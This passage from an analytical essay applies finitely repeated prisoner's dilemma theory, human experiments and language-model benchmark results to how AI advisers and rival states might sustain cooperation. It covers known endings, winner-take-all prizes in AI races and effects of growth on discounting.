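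Two capable advisers might still be able to rely on this mechanism, because accurate knowledge of the rival is not enough to destroy it. In an extension by Kreps and colleagues, B may know that A is selfish, but as long as A isn't sure that B knows, A keeps imitating tit for tat and B does better by acting as if deceived. The result holds with further layers of uncertainty about what the other player knows, and fails only when it is common knowledge that A is not a reciprocator.

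AI advice could bring that about if both sides used the same well-documented system and each knew that the other always followed its recommendations. If people make the final decision, some may return favours and punish betrayal whatever the advice, and the possibility of meeting such a person keeps p above zero. An adviser can then recommend restraint early in a long game, but it has to estimate p and should expect the rival to stop cooperating before the last round.

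### An end that the players know but not in common

Neyman's own solution keeps the players fully rational and changes only what they know about the length of the game. Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in Repeated Games When the Number of Stages is not Commonly Known*, proved that even an exponentially small departure from common knowledge of the length makes cooperation possible. In the discussion-paper version, the players always know the number of rounds to within one. They know it exactly with a probability of, say, 99 per cent, and in a 1,000-round game this knowledge would then be ten layers deep (each player knows the number, knows that the other knows it, and so on). The full argument for defection in round 1 would need hundreds more layers. The published version allows a slightly wider margin of error in what the players know.

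*Finitely repeated prisoners’ dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012) describes an experiment in which one player receives the true number of rounds, the other receives that number minus five, and neither knows which it has. If A's number is 20, A knows that the game ends after round 20 or round 25. If the true number is 25, B's number is 25, and B thinks the game might last 30 rounds. B must then consider that A might hold 30 and think 35 possible. Each player knows a limit on the game's length, but no limit is common knowledge, so backward induction has no last round to start from. The game has an equilibrium in which both players cooperate until the second-last round, and another in which they defect throughout.

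Salmi (2024), in *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, studied a more familiar case, in which each partner privately knows when it will leave and the game ends with the first departure. If the two dates are independent, cooperation can last until the final round. A partner about to enter its second-last round thinks the other probably expects to stay longer, so it keeps cooperating to avoid losing the other's cooperation in the next round. In the running example, suppose B is cooperating now. If A cheats, it gains 2 points now but loses 4 in its own last round if B would still have been cooperating then. A therefore does at least as well by cooperating if the chance of that is at least one half.

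If the two dates are likely to coincide, this simple plan fails. Salmi proved that cooperation is still possible in that case, as long as there is some chance that the dates differ and the risk of the game ending in any round is low enough. The players cooperate for a long time and start to defect at random as their own dates approach. If both dates are public, cooperation disappears.

Advisers can harm cooperation here by making forecasts of the end public, but their better reasoning does no damage, because the players in these models already reason perfectly. A forecast that both sides have read, and know the other has read, is worse for cooperation than two equally accurate private forecasts. Salmi suggests that organisations facing structural change might tell employees individually how it affects them instead of making an announcement. An honest adviser might similarly suggest that its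 principal keep their exit date private. The adviser may still be unable to count on cooperation, because always defecting remains an equilibrium and the other side may expect it.

### Ignoring the last small gain

A player might not bother to take the last available profit. Radner (1980), in *Collusive Behavior in Noncooperative Epsilon-Equilibria of Oligopolies with Long but Finite Lives*, showed that firms content to come close to their best response can sustain collusion if the industry lasts long enough. If A and B both follow the trigger strategy for ten rounds, A can gain most by defecting in round 10, which earns 32 points instead of 30. That gain averages 0.2 points per round, and in a game of 1,000 rounds it would average 0.002. Players who ignore gains that small can cooperate to the end.

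Benoît and Krishna (1996) raise two objections. A small average gain can add up to a large total over a long game, and a total that is small compared with the whole game's payoffs can be large compared with those that remain. In round 10, the choice is between 5 points and 3, and a player who reaches that round has little reason to treat the difference as negligible. Benoît and Krishna also report a stronger result by Chou and Geanakoplos for games in which restraint comes in degrees, where players need to overlook only an arbitrarily small total gain. A player then gives up almost nothing by showing slight restraint in the last round, and the threat of withdrawing it can support more restraint earlier.

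Ignoring small gains is a poor basis for advice between capable rivals. An honest adviser has to mention the 2 points, which may be a great deal of money or power when the stakes are large. There is some evidence that more capable language models respond more closely to such incentives. Across eight models, Zhu and colleagues found that those built for reasoning withheld help when nothing would reward it and gave it when a reputation was worth having, while chat models often helped too much. The division was not clean, because in a setting where selfish agents should never help, GPT-4o mini helped 36 per cent of the time but two other chat models never did. Ignoring small gains is most believable when the last possible round is extremely distant, as in the game with a limit of 1,000 rounds, because the expected gain from planning a last-round defection is then practically zero.

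A recent proposal gets full cooperation from a different restriction. The game theorist Mehmet Mars Seven (2026), in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, defined a simple Nash equilibrium, in which each player chooses one behavioural rule and applies it at every decision. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the player picks a single probability of following the trigger strategy and uses it in all H rounds. Write T for the payoff from cheating a cooperator, R for mutual restraint and P for mutual defection. Full cooperation is then an equilibrium exactly when

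(H − 1)(R − P) ≥ 2(T − R).

The factor of 2 comes from averaging. A player who lowers the probability slightly below 1 is about equally likely to lapse first in any of the H rounds. A lapse gains the player T − R once and loses them R − P in each remaining round, of which there are (H − 1)/2 on average. With the payoffs 5, 3 and 1, the condition becomes 2(H − 1) ≥ 4, so three rounds are enough. In a three-round game, a lapse loses 4 points in round 1, 2 points in round 2 and none in round 3, so the average loss is 2, equal to the gain.

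Standard equilibrium lets a player change its action in one round without changing it in others. Seven's concept rules this out, so a player who defects in the last round also becomes more likely to defect in every earlier one. Rubinstein made a related argument in 1991, that people generally treat even a short game with a known end as if it had no end. Benoît and Krishna found this hard to believe of otherwise rational players in a game of twenty rounds, and noted that it doesn't explain why cooperation typically breaks down near the end.

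Seven's condition could describe a simple program that cannot tell one round from another, or an organisation that has bound itself to a single policy and can prove it. It gives no assurance against a rival whose adviser can count the rounds, because that adviser will recommend cooperating until the last round and then defecting. A's adviser can foresee this, so the unravelling starts again.

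## What people and language models do as a known end approaches

Backward induction predicts defection in the last round and in every round before it, and the two predictions need separate evidence. To defect in the last round, a player only needs to notice that nobody can punish them afterwards. Full unravelling, in which defection spreads back to round 1, also depends on what each player expects the other to do.

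Defection in round 1 is weak evidence of unravelling, because a player who never looks beyond the present round also defects. It is better evidence if the same player cooperates when the game has no known end. Another sign is that the first defection comes earlier as people play more matches (complete repeated games).

### People learn to defect earlier, but slowly

In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018) reanalysed five earlier studies and ran a new experiment. Participants in the new experiment played many matches of either four or eight rounds, under payoffs that made cooperation either easier or harder. Both the length and the payoffs affected how much people cooperated at the start, though neither would have mattered if people had reasoned all the way back from the end.

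Embrey and colleagues attributed much of this to the risk of trying to cooperate. In the running example, suppose A chooses between the trigger strategy and always defecting, and doesn't know which of the two B will play. In a match of H rounds, the trigger strategy is better for A if the chance that B also plays it is at least 1/(2H − 3). That is 1 in 5 for four rounds and 1 in 13 for eight. For ten rounds it is 1 in 17, the same as in a game with a random ending and a δ of 0.9, which lasts ten rounds on average. A known end makes no difference here because the calculation leaves out the option of cooperating first and defecting late.

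With practice, people came to use threshold strategies, which cooperate as long as the partner does and then defect from a chosen round onwards. Among pairs that cooperated, the first defection came earlier as players gained experience, under every combination of game length and payoffs. Embrey and colleagues could therefore reconcile earlier studies that had seemed to disagree about whether experience reduces cooperation. Practice can raise cooperation in the early rounds while lowering it in the late ones, so the average over all rounds may rise even as players begin defecting sooner.

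The payoffs help explain the slow pace. If B plans to start defecting in round 10, A earns 28 points by starting in round 10 too, 30 by starting in round 9, 28 by starting in round 8 and 26 by starting in round 7. A player who starts defecting one round before the other gains a little, but one who follows the theoretical solution and defects from round 1 gets only 14.

Laboratory sessions last an hour or two, which may be too short to show where this process ends. In *Resilient Cooperators Stabilize Long-Run Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round matches over twenty consecutive weekdays. For several days the typical first defection came earlier and earlier in the match, as in shorter experiments, but the unravelling levelled off after about a week. Mao and colleagues called roughly 40 per cent of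 the players resilient cooperators, because they refused to join the unravelling even at a significant cost to themselves.

Such people change the best strategy for everyone else. In the running example, a player who first defects one round earlier than planned gains 2 points against a partner who had planned to defect in the same round, but loses 2 against a partner who would have cooperated for longer. If all the selfish players plan to defect first in the same round, steady cooperators must make up half of the population to remove the incentive to defect earlier. A smaller share can be enough if the selfish players' planned rounds stay spread out. Using a learning model, Mao and colleagues predicted that a large enough minority of steady cooperators could stop the unravelling permanently.

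Selfish players may cooperate because they are imitating reciprocators, as in Kreps and colleagues' theory, but the theory's formula does not guarantee any cooperation in matches as short as ten rounds.

The matches were also for small sums, so a resilient cooperator gives up little in any one match. They can also win some of it back from the next partner. A government or company that expects its rival to gain a lasting advantage in the last round could lose far more by continuing to cooperate, and it has no second match in which to recover.

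### Fast reactions with a fixed end

*A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012) reports an experiment in which participants played a 60-second prisoner's dilemma and knew when each match would end. They still cooperated at a high rate when they could change their moves at almost any moment. When the minute was divided into eight rounds, cooperation was less than half as high. In follow-up sessions, it rose almost in proportion as the rounds became shorter, and with one-second rounds it came close to the continuous level.

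Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015) compared fixed and random endings in *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time*. Matches with a fixed end lasted exactly 20 or 60 seconds, and those with a random end lasted that long on average. People found it easier to establish and maintain cooperation when the end was fixed. They still defected near the end, but they did so later as they gained experience, the opposite of what Embrey and colleagues found in games with a few separate rounds.

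Suppose payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 accrue every second, and B needs half a second to react but would otherwise cooperate to the end. If A defects five seconds before the end, it gains 1 point before B reacts and then loses 9. If A waits until the last half-second, it gains the same 1 point and loses nothing. A therefore has good reason to wait, and B suffers little if A does. A minute with half-second reactions is like 120 rounds, so even if one player defects several rounds before the end, the pair loses only a few seconds of cooperation.

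These experiments strengthen the case for a short response lag between rivals who can see the end of their contest. But the players could see each other's actions perfectly, which AI developers and governments seldom can.

### Language models in the final round

The broadest test of language models is *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), which covers 25 models from seven developers. Its games include the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt gives both the total number of rounds and the current one, so the model can tell which round is last. The table shows the percentage of ten-round games in which selected models cooperated in a given round.

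| | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 79.2 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 75.6 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 73.6 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 65.6 | 54.1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 41.1 | 30.4 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 57.4 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 clearly recognised the last round, but their cooperation did not unravel from there back to the first. The choice of opponents, rather than partial unravelling, probably accounts for most of the gradual decline before round 10. The nine most capable models, including every model in the table except GPT-5 Nano, played only against fixed scripts, some of which defect often. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 per cent of the time after an opponent had cooperated and 4.5 per cent of the time after a defection,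 so its overall rate fell once the hostile scripts had started defecting.

There is also no reason to expect full unravelling against fixed scripts. A script such as tit for tat doesn't change its play as the end approaches, so the best reply is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. Gemini 3 Pro's pattern is close to this. The test can't show what two such models would do if each expected the other to defect in round 10. Gemini 3 Flash is a smaller model that did play other models, and its cooperation also dropped sharply as the final round arrived.

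GPT-5 Nano defected from the start, as full unravelling predicts. But it cooperated only 2 per cent of the time after its opponent cooperated, and Affonso classed it as an unconditional defector. There was no comparison game without a known end, so its behaviour is not evidence that it reasoned backwards from the end.

The newer Claude models cooperated in more than half of the final rounds. Affonso, drawing on earlier research, puts the human rate at 10 to 20 per cent. The models' written reasoning still referred to fairness and mutual benefit in those rounds. Affonso suggests that training may have made cooperation a goal in itself for these models, but notes that they may just not apply backward induction to such choices.

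A model that doesn't defect in round 10 loses points for its principal. But if it is known for this, it could help cooperation earlier in the game, because a rival would have to consider the real chance that it is playing against a reciprocator.

The figures for any single model are rough. Each of the nine most capable models played every combination of game and opponent only once, for a total of 56 to 90 cooperation games. The rates also pool several kinds of game, including public goods games and one about a shared resource. The models chose moves for themselves, and they may advise a person differently.

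### Do models reason back from the end?

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) changed the horizon while keeping the game the same. Four copies of a model each received 20 tokens per round and could put any number into a common pot. Each token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to every player, so the contributor lost 0.6 while the group gained. Some prompts announced ten rounds. Others gave an 80 per cent chance of continuing after each round, which is above the 50 per cent minimum at which full contribution can be an equilibrium.

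The models came from one family, Qwen 2.5, and ranged from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Only the instruction-trained version of the largest model responded to the kind of horizon. It contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the end was uncertain, even though that game was expected to last only five rounds.

In the ten-round game, contributions stayed flat or rose at every model size. In the human data Teo used for comparison, from 96 people in St. Gallen, they fell by 0.91 tokens per round. When the prompt announced the final round, the largest model still gave roughly its usual amount in almost every test. It distinguished between fixed and open-ended games but showed neither last-round defection nor unravelling. Teo concludes that the model recalled a level of cooperation suited to the type of game instead of working one out from the current round.

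The final-round test is flawed, at least in Teo's example prompt. The prompt describes a ten-round game, lists the results of only two rounds and then identifies the current round as the last, which could confuse a model. Model size may also explain the contrast with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1, as Teo suggests that backward induction may appear only in models larger than those tested.

A more direct test for unravelling is to track the round of first defection across many matches, as Mao and colleagues did with people. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) set up groups of five copies of the same model, and every pair in a group played a ten-round match with a stated end. The copies then played again, knowing how often players had cooperated and defected in earlier matches but not who had done so. The five models tested, which had 7 to 12 billion parameters, often lacked the human pattern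 of cooperating for a time and then defecting for good. Some switched back and forth or defected at random early on, so the round of first defection was a poor measure of unravelling.

Jung and colleagues also instructed two of the five copies to be resilient cooperators, matching the 40 per cent share Mao and colleagues found. In the three reasoning models, the other copies cooperated about 9 percentage points more on average and first defected 0.6 rounds later. In the two ordinary instruction-following models, the other copies cooperated about 10 points less. So although steady cooperators seem to protect cooperation among people, they can't be relied on to do so among AI systems.

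The reasoning of one model, Qwen3-8B, shows how a player can defect early without backward induction. In round 3 of a thirty-round match, it compared the expected payoffs for that round alone, found that defection was better whatever the opponent did, and defected. In the ten-round matches, it cooperated more and defected later when Jung and colleagues reminded it that the best move in one round may not give the highest total. A player reasoning back from the end would already be maximising its total, so the reminder would give it no new reason to cooperate.

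### Fixed and random endings compared

In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) ran six models through a version of Dal Bó's experiment on random and fixed endings and compared the results with his human data. The percentages of cooperative choices were as follows.

| Rounds, expected or fixed | People, random end | People, fixed end | Models, random end | Models, fixed end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
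| 1 | 9.2 | 10.3 | 33.3 | 16.2 |
| 2 | 27.4 | 10.1 | 38.4 | 21.4 |
| 4 | 37.6 | 21.4 | 37.8 | 24.0 |

The models' close resemblance to people in the last row is misleading, because much of their apparent response to the future was a response to wording, as the first row shows. A game with no chance of continuing is the same as a game of one round, and people treated the two alike, but the models cooperated twice as often when given the first description. Claude 3.5 cooperated every time when told that the chance of another round was zero, but only 37.5 per cent of the time when told that there would be one round.

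Averages over whole matches can't separate last-round defection from unravelling either. Two of the three reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, almost never cooperated when the end was fixed, which would fit full unravelling. But they also cooperated no more than 9 per cent of the time under random endings, even at a δ of 0.75, where steady cooperation can be an equilibrium with these payoffs, so their defection doesn't seem to have depended on knowing when the match would end.

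### When the prompt hides the end

A test of backward induction also fails if the players never learn when the game ends. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected this error in their own earlier work. They had judged models' cooperation against the prediction for a game with a known last round. They checked the transcripts and found that every game had lasted 15 rounds but that no prompt had included this number. The models' cooperation rates of 89 to 95 per cent through round 15 are therefore not evidence of how they treat a visible end.

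The same audit found that some models had run out of space and returned empty answers, which the software silently replaced with fixed moves. These replacements can make a model appear to cooperate or defect habitually when it made no decision.

Even sound results go out of date quickly. In Affonso's data, cooperation fell from 50 per cent in OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8 to 57 per cent over successive versions. The developers have since released successors to even the newest models in these experiments. None of the tests put real money or power at risk. A player who relies on a rival's AI to keep cooperating near the end would need to test the version the rival is using, in a game with a stated last round and an opponent that also knows which round is last.

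## When one successful defection ends the game

In the games so far, B can punish A's defection for as long as the game lasts. Some defections could permanently remove that ability. A firm might gain a lead that lets it drive its rival out of the market, or a state might acquire a weapon that its rival cannot counter. Such a gain is a winner-take-all prize, and adding one to the running example changes the effect of patience.

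### The chance of winning outright

Suppose A defects while B restrains. With probability q, A wins outright and collects w in every later round. Otherwise B punishes for ever and A gets 1 in every later round, as before. The comparison is simplest in averages per round, which means multiplying each total by (1 − δ). Steady restraint then averages 3, and it is at least as good as defection when

3 ≥ (1 − δ)5 + δ(qw + (1 − q)1).

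With w = 10 and δ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 1.4 + 8.1q, so restraint fails once q passes about 0.20. Rearranging the condition separates the prize from the discounting:

q(w − 1) ≤ 4 − 2/δ.

If q is 0, this is the familiar minimum of δ = 0.5. The table gives the highest q at which restraint still pays.

| δ | w = 5 | w = 10 | w = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 17% | 7% | 0.7% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 15% | 1.3% |
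| 0.9 | 44% | 20% | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 49% | 22% | 2.0% |
| approaching 1 | 50% | 22% | 2.0% |

However patient the players are, the right-hand side of the rearranged condition never exceeds 2. For w = 10, patience therefore cannot sustain restraint if q is above 2/9. Above that ceiling, more patience makes defecting more attractive. If q is 0.3, A's total gain from defecting is 2.7 points when δ is 0.5, 8.3 points when δ is 0.9 and 71 points when δ is 0.99. In the ordinary repeated game, patience discourages defection because only the punishment lies in the future. Here the prize lies in the future too, so patience also makes the prize worth more.

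The formula also assumes that any event that could end the rivalry would end the prize too, but a winner may be safe from such events. With the earlier discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a hazard rate of 0.5 a year and a three-month response lag, a prize that escapes the hazard is worth about ten times as much as one exposed to it. A shorter horizon can then weaken restraint both by lowering δ and by making a lasting prize larger relative to everything else.

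### If someone can also win during the punishment

So far, nobody wins once both sides are defecting. That is hard to defend in a technology race, where B's retaliation would be to race as well. Suppose instead that each round of mutual defection settles the contest with probability h, that each side is equally likely to win, and that the loser gets L in every later round. The average value of the punishment phase is then

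V = [(1 − δ) + δh(w + L)/2] / [1 − δ(1 − h)],

and V replaces the final 1 in the original condition. With w = 10 and δ = 0.9, the highest q at which restraint pays becomes:

| Loser's payoff per round | h = 0 | h = 5% | h = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 7% | restraint never pays |
| −8 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| −15 | 20% | 28% | 32% |

If the loser gets 0, an even chance of winning is worth 5 a round, which is more than the 3 from mutual restraint. B's retaliation then does little to deter A, because A would prefer the contest it starts to continued restraint. If the loser gets −8, an even chance is worth 1, the same as mutual defection, so the original simplification doesn't change the result. If the loser gets less than −8, the threat of an open race deters A more than the original punishment did. An honest adviser therefore has to estimate the payoff from losing as well as the payoff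 from winning.

### Games that cannot return to an earlier state

A stochastic game is a repeated game in which the payoffs depend on a changing state, such as each firm's technology, that the players' actions can influence. Dutta (1995), in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, extended the folk theorem to a wide range of these games. The extension requires that, for every state, no single player can prevent the game from reaching it again, a condition that Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009) state precisely in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*. The other players can then make sure that today's state has little effect on the distant future, which is what very patient players care about. Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues (2011) proved a folk theorem under the related condition that, in the limit as players become more patient, the possible equilibrium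 payoffs do not depend on where the game starts.

An outright win breaks both conditions because it leads to an absorbing state, which the game never leaves. Fudenberg and Yamamoto note that absorbing states allow kinds of backward induction that have no real counterpart in ordinary repeated games. They add that any single encounter can be described as the first round of a stochastic game with two states, one of them absorbing. The imagined week-long contest between two AI-equipped groups is such a game, and adding later rounds to its description doesn't make it a repeated one.

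One objection to the whole argument is that a lead in technology may not last, which would lower the effective value of w. Suppose the winner gets 10 points a round for five rounds on average, after which both sides return to mutual defection. At a δ of 0.9, this prize is worth the same as a permanent one of about 4.2 a round, and restraint is the better choice up to a q of 55 per cent. At a δ of 0.99, it is worth the same as a permanent 1.4 a round, and even a certain win would not justify defecting. So when an advantage is temporary, patience again supports restraint, however large the advantage is while it lasts.

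Players can also sustain restraint when a defection could win a permanent prize, if they react quickly enough. Pęski and Wiseman (2015), in *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes*, allow absorbing states, such as when a firm's breakthrough captures a market for good. They shorten the time between moves while holding fixed the players' discount rate and the rate at which the state can change in a year. The players can then use the many moves before any breakthrough to reward and punish each other, provided that public signals reveal enough about who did what.

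In the running example, suppose an unanswered defection would take two years on average to produce a win, and that B's response removes A's chance of winning. With a prize of 10 a round, restraint is worthwhile only if B responds within about four and a half months, compared with about fifteen months at the same discount and hazard rates without a prize. The objection that rivals would retaliate before an advantage matured is therefore a claim about q. It depends on how quickly B responds relative to the speed of the breakthrough, and on whether that response stops A, which merely joining the race might not do.

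### Models of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race in which the first powerful AI transforms the world. *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* (Han, Pereira and Lenaerts) describes it as a model in which each team has a reason to finish first and therefore to skimp on safety, and the teams do not adapt to one another over time. Any restraint must then come from a team's own fear of disaster, since nobody can reward or punish the team later.

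*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) divides the race into W development steps. At each step, two teams choose whether to follow safety procedures. Skipping them saves a cost and makes a team s times as fast, but a team that always skips them has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains. Teams earn income from a market at each step, and the first to finish takes a much larger prize, which they share if they finish together.

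When W is small, the prize matters far more than the market income. Two unsafe teams reach it s times sooner than two safe ones but keep it only with probability 1 − p, so both do better if both are safe when

s(1 − p) < 1, or p > 1 − 1/s.

An unsafe team that faces a safe one takes the whole prize, however. Against an opponent equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a safe team expects half of an even share. An unsafe team expects the average of a whole prize and half a prize, s times sooner and with probability 1 − p of keeping it. Safe conduct is the better choice only if

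p > 1 − 1/(3s).

With s = 1.5, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Between them, both teams would be better off if both acted safely, but unsafe conduct spreads. Reciprocity does not move either threshold, because a team that starts safely and then copies its rival's last move falls one step behind before it reacts, and in this model a team that is one step behind loses the whole prize.

Han and colleagues set the prize at 10,000 and the market income at 4 per step. In a race of 100 steps, the prize averages 100 per step, and unsafe teams took over the simulated population at a p of 60 per cent. In a race of a million steps, the prize averages 0.01 per step, and safe and reciprocating teams took over. When monitoring was weak, reciprocating teams did better against unsafe teams than unconditionally safe teams did. In these long races, teams could be too cautious where the risk was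 low. In both kinds of race, adding teams widened the range in which individual incentives conflict with the common interest.

The teams in these simulations copy whichever behavior has earned more, so they resemble firms following industry practice more than governments with capable advisers. The rule that a team loses everything if it loses one step is also extreme.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) makes nearly the opposite assumption. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can take over all or nearly all of the mental work that matters to an economy or a military. In the model, two countries choose each round between a baseline and an accelerated pace. AGI arrives with a fixed probability in each round, whatever they choose, and ends the game. Acceleration affects which country gets there first.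 If at least one country is accelerating when AGI arrives, both suffer a shared loss c, which represents catastrophic risks such as losing control of the system.

Let h now be the chance that AGI arrives in a given round, G the difference between finishing first and second, and x the chance that a country at the baseline pace wins against an accelerating one. If the payoffs before AGI are the usual 5, 3 and 1, their condition for restraint under a permanent trigger strategy becomes

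c + 2(1 − h)/h > h(½ − x)G + 4(1 − h).

If x is one quarter and c is 0, restraint holds for G up to 576 points when AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round. At 30 per cent, it holds only up to about 25 points. At 50 per cent, it does not hold for any positive G, though each point of shared cost would allow 8 points of G.

The figure of 576 is high because a secret head start helps only if AGI arrives in the same round. Once the other country notices, both accelerate on equal terms and the cheat retains no advantage. But for Han and colleagues, a one-step lead lasts until the end. Much of the disagreement about whether repetition can restrain an AI race is therefore about how long a lead lasts. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a laggard might benefit from the leader's efforts. This would reduce G, and a large enough second-mover advantage would give each country a reason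 to let the other go first.

### Promises that a stronger side will not keep

If A could win today, B might offer A concessions to hold back. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explained why such a bargain can fail even when both sides understand the situation perfectly. B, the weaker side for now, must promise A at least as much as A could secure by force. If power later shifts toward B far and fast enough, B will want to break that promise. A foresees this and acts while it is still stronger.

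Suppose two sides divide 6 points in each round. A could use force now to secure 4 points a round permanently, leaving 1 for B and wasting 1. From the next round on, B will be strong enough to hold A to 1 point a round. The most B can credibly offer is all 6 points now and 1 point in each later round, which gives A a discounted average of 6(1 − δ) + δ points a round. At a δ of 0.9, that is 1.5 points, compared with 4 from using force. A would accept only if δ were 0.4 or less, so greater patience again makes peace harder to sustain. A permanent split of 4.5 points for A and 1.5 for B would leave both better off than if A used force, but B cannot commit to keeping that split once it is stronger. Faster AI progress would make this problem worse if it caused a large shift in power between one bargain and the next.

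A side may also attack out of fear. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) describe Powell's argument that an advantage from striking first has the same effect as a rapid shift in power, because a side that holds back lets its opponent take the advantage. In the running example, this means A must be more confident that B is a trigger player before it opens with restraint. With a δ of 0.9 and no prize, a chance of only 1 in 17 was enough. Suppose now that a side that defects against restraint has a 10 per cent chance of winning, with w = 10, and that nobody can win while both defect. A then needs a chance of about 1 in 5 if the loser gets 0, and of more than 1 in 2 if the loser gets −8. The prize is too small to make two trigger players defect against each other, but an honest adviser who was unsure about B could still tell A to defect.

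### Would a lead in AI be decisive?

The argument for a high q and a high w rests mostly on forecasts. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 claim that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". It also quotes Hunter Ash, who compares AI with nuclear weapons. A state can build a nuclear weapon without using it, and can still fire back if attacked. Ash argues that building AGI and using it would be the same act, and that the loser would have no time to build its own. If he is right, any response by B would come too late.

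States can, however, sabotage a rival's bid for sole dominance before it succeeds. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a deterrence regime based on such sabotage, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Sabotage lowers q. With w = 10 and δ = 0.9, if an undisturbed attempt would win half the time, rivals would have to stop about six attempts in ten to lower q enough for restraint to pay.

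The ability to sabotage can itself be a reason to strike early, and on this point *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, is less hopeful. Root models the United States and China, starting with a single encounter in which mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. He then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and the "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, and finds that each makes the rivalry worse.

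The finding on repetition conflicts with the folk theorem, but the condition on q and w offers one possible explanation. When q(w − 1) is above 2, a longer future increases the total gain from defecting. When it is below 2, repetition can still help, so Root's result is not a general law about rivals with powerful weapons.

Other RAND papers propose reducing the gain from a breakthrough without threatening to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States build the resilience and countermeasures to withstand a rival's AI-enabled military capabilities. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also favours mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war. If B can withstand A's breakthrough and still retaliate, the breakthrough is not an outright win,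 and q falls. If A wins but can extract less from B, w falls. Unlike sabotage, neither change requires B to detect A's project in time.

### When winning may harm the winner

The winner of an AI race might lose control of the AI it built. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives each side a payoff of zero if neither builds the system, and treats losing the race as being as bad as winning is good. Whichever side builds it first risks a catastrophe. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a risk above 10 per cent makes building worse than mutual restraint. Each side then prefers to hold back if the other does, and to build if the other builds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium even in a single encounter, without any threat of later punishment. The one-round version of Abraham and colleagues' model is also a stag hunt when c is greater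 than (½ − x)G.

In the repeated example, the risk of catastrophe reduces the expected value of w. Suppose winning pays 10 a round and catastrophe −90. At a δ of 0.9, a catastrophe risk of about 7 per cent makes defection not worthwhile even if it is certain to succeed. But the decision depends on what each side believes. If A puts the risk at 2 per cent, it still values a win at 8 a round, and an adviser who shared that estimate would recommend defecting once q passed about 25 per cent. A reader of the post objected that some leaders might also value winning much more, for instance if they expected advanced AI to greatly extend their own lives. Even if both sides fear catastrophe enough to hold back, each needs assurance that the other does too.

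In Root's model too, cumulative risk can restore cooperation. When he adds existential and systemic dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous systems, both countries support non-proliferation under some conditions. In the running example, suppose each round of mutual defection carries a 2 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves both sides with −20 in every later round. With w = 10, δ = 0.9 and no outright win during the punishment phase, the highest q at which restraint is the better choice rises from 20 to 41 per cent. The danger makes the punishment more severe, and because it grows with every round of racing, it matters most to players who care about the future. But B faces the danger too, so A may doubt that B would answer a single defection with an endless race.

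## How fast economic growth changes the weight of future payoffs

The examples so far have mostly used a fixed discount rate of 5 per cent a year, but economic growth can change that rate. If AI makes people much richer within a few years, one more unit of consumption will matter less to them then than it does now, and the threat of losing it may deter them less. Economists express this with the Ramsey rule, named after the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey:

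r = ρ + ηg.

Here r is the real interest rate, or the rate after inflation. Pure impatience, ρ, is the yearly rate at which people discount later well-being just because it is later. Consumption per person grows at the yearly rate g, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Doubling a person's consumption halves the value of one more unit to them if η is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if η is 2.

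To derive the rule, suppose a person lends one unit today and gets back exp(r) units in a year. Waiting multiplies the value of each unit by exp(−ρ), and being richer by then multiplies it by a further exp(−ηg), so the repayment is worth exp(r − ρ − ηg) times as much to the lender as the unit lent. People lend more when this ratio is above one and less when it is below one, so the interest rate settles where the ratio equals one. The exponent is then zero, which gives r = ρ + ηg.

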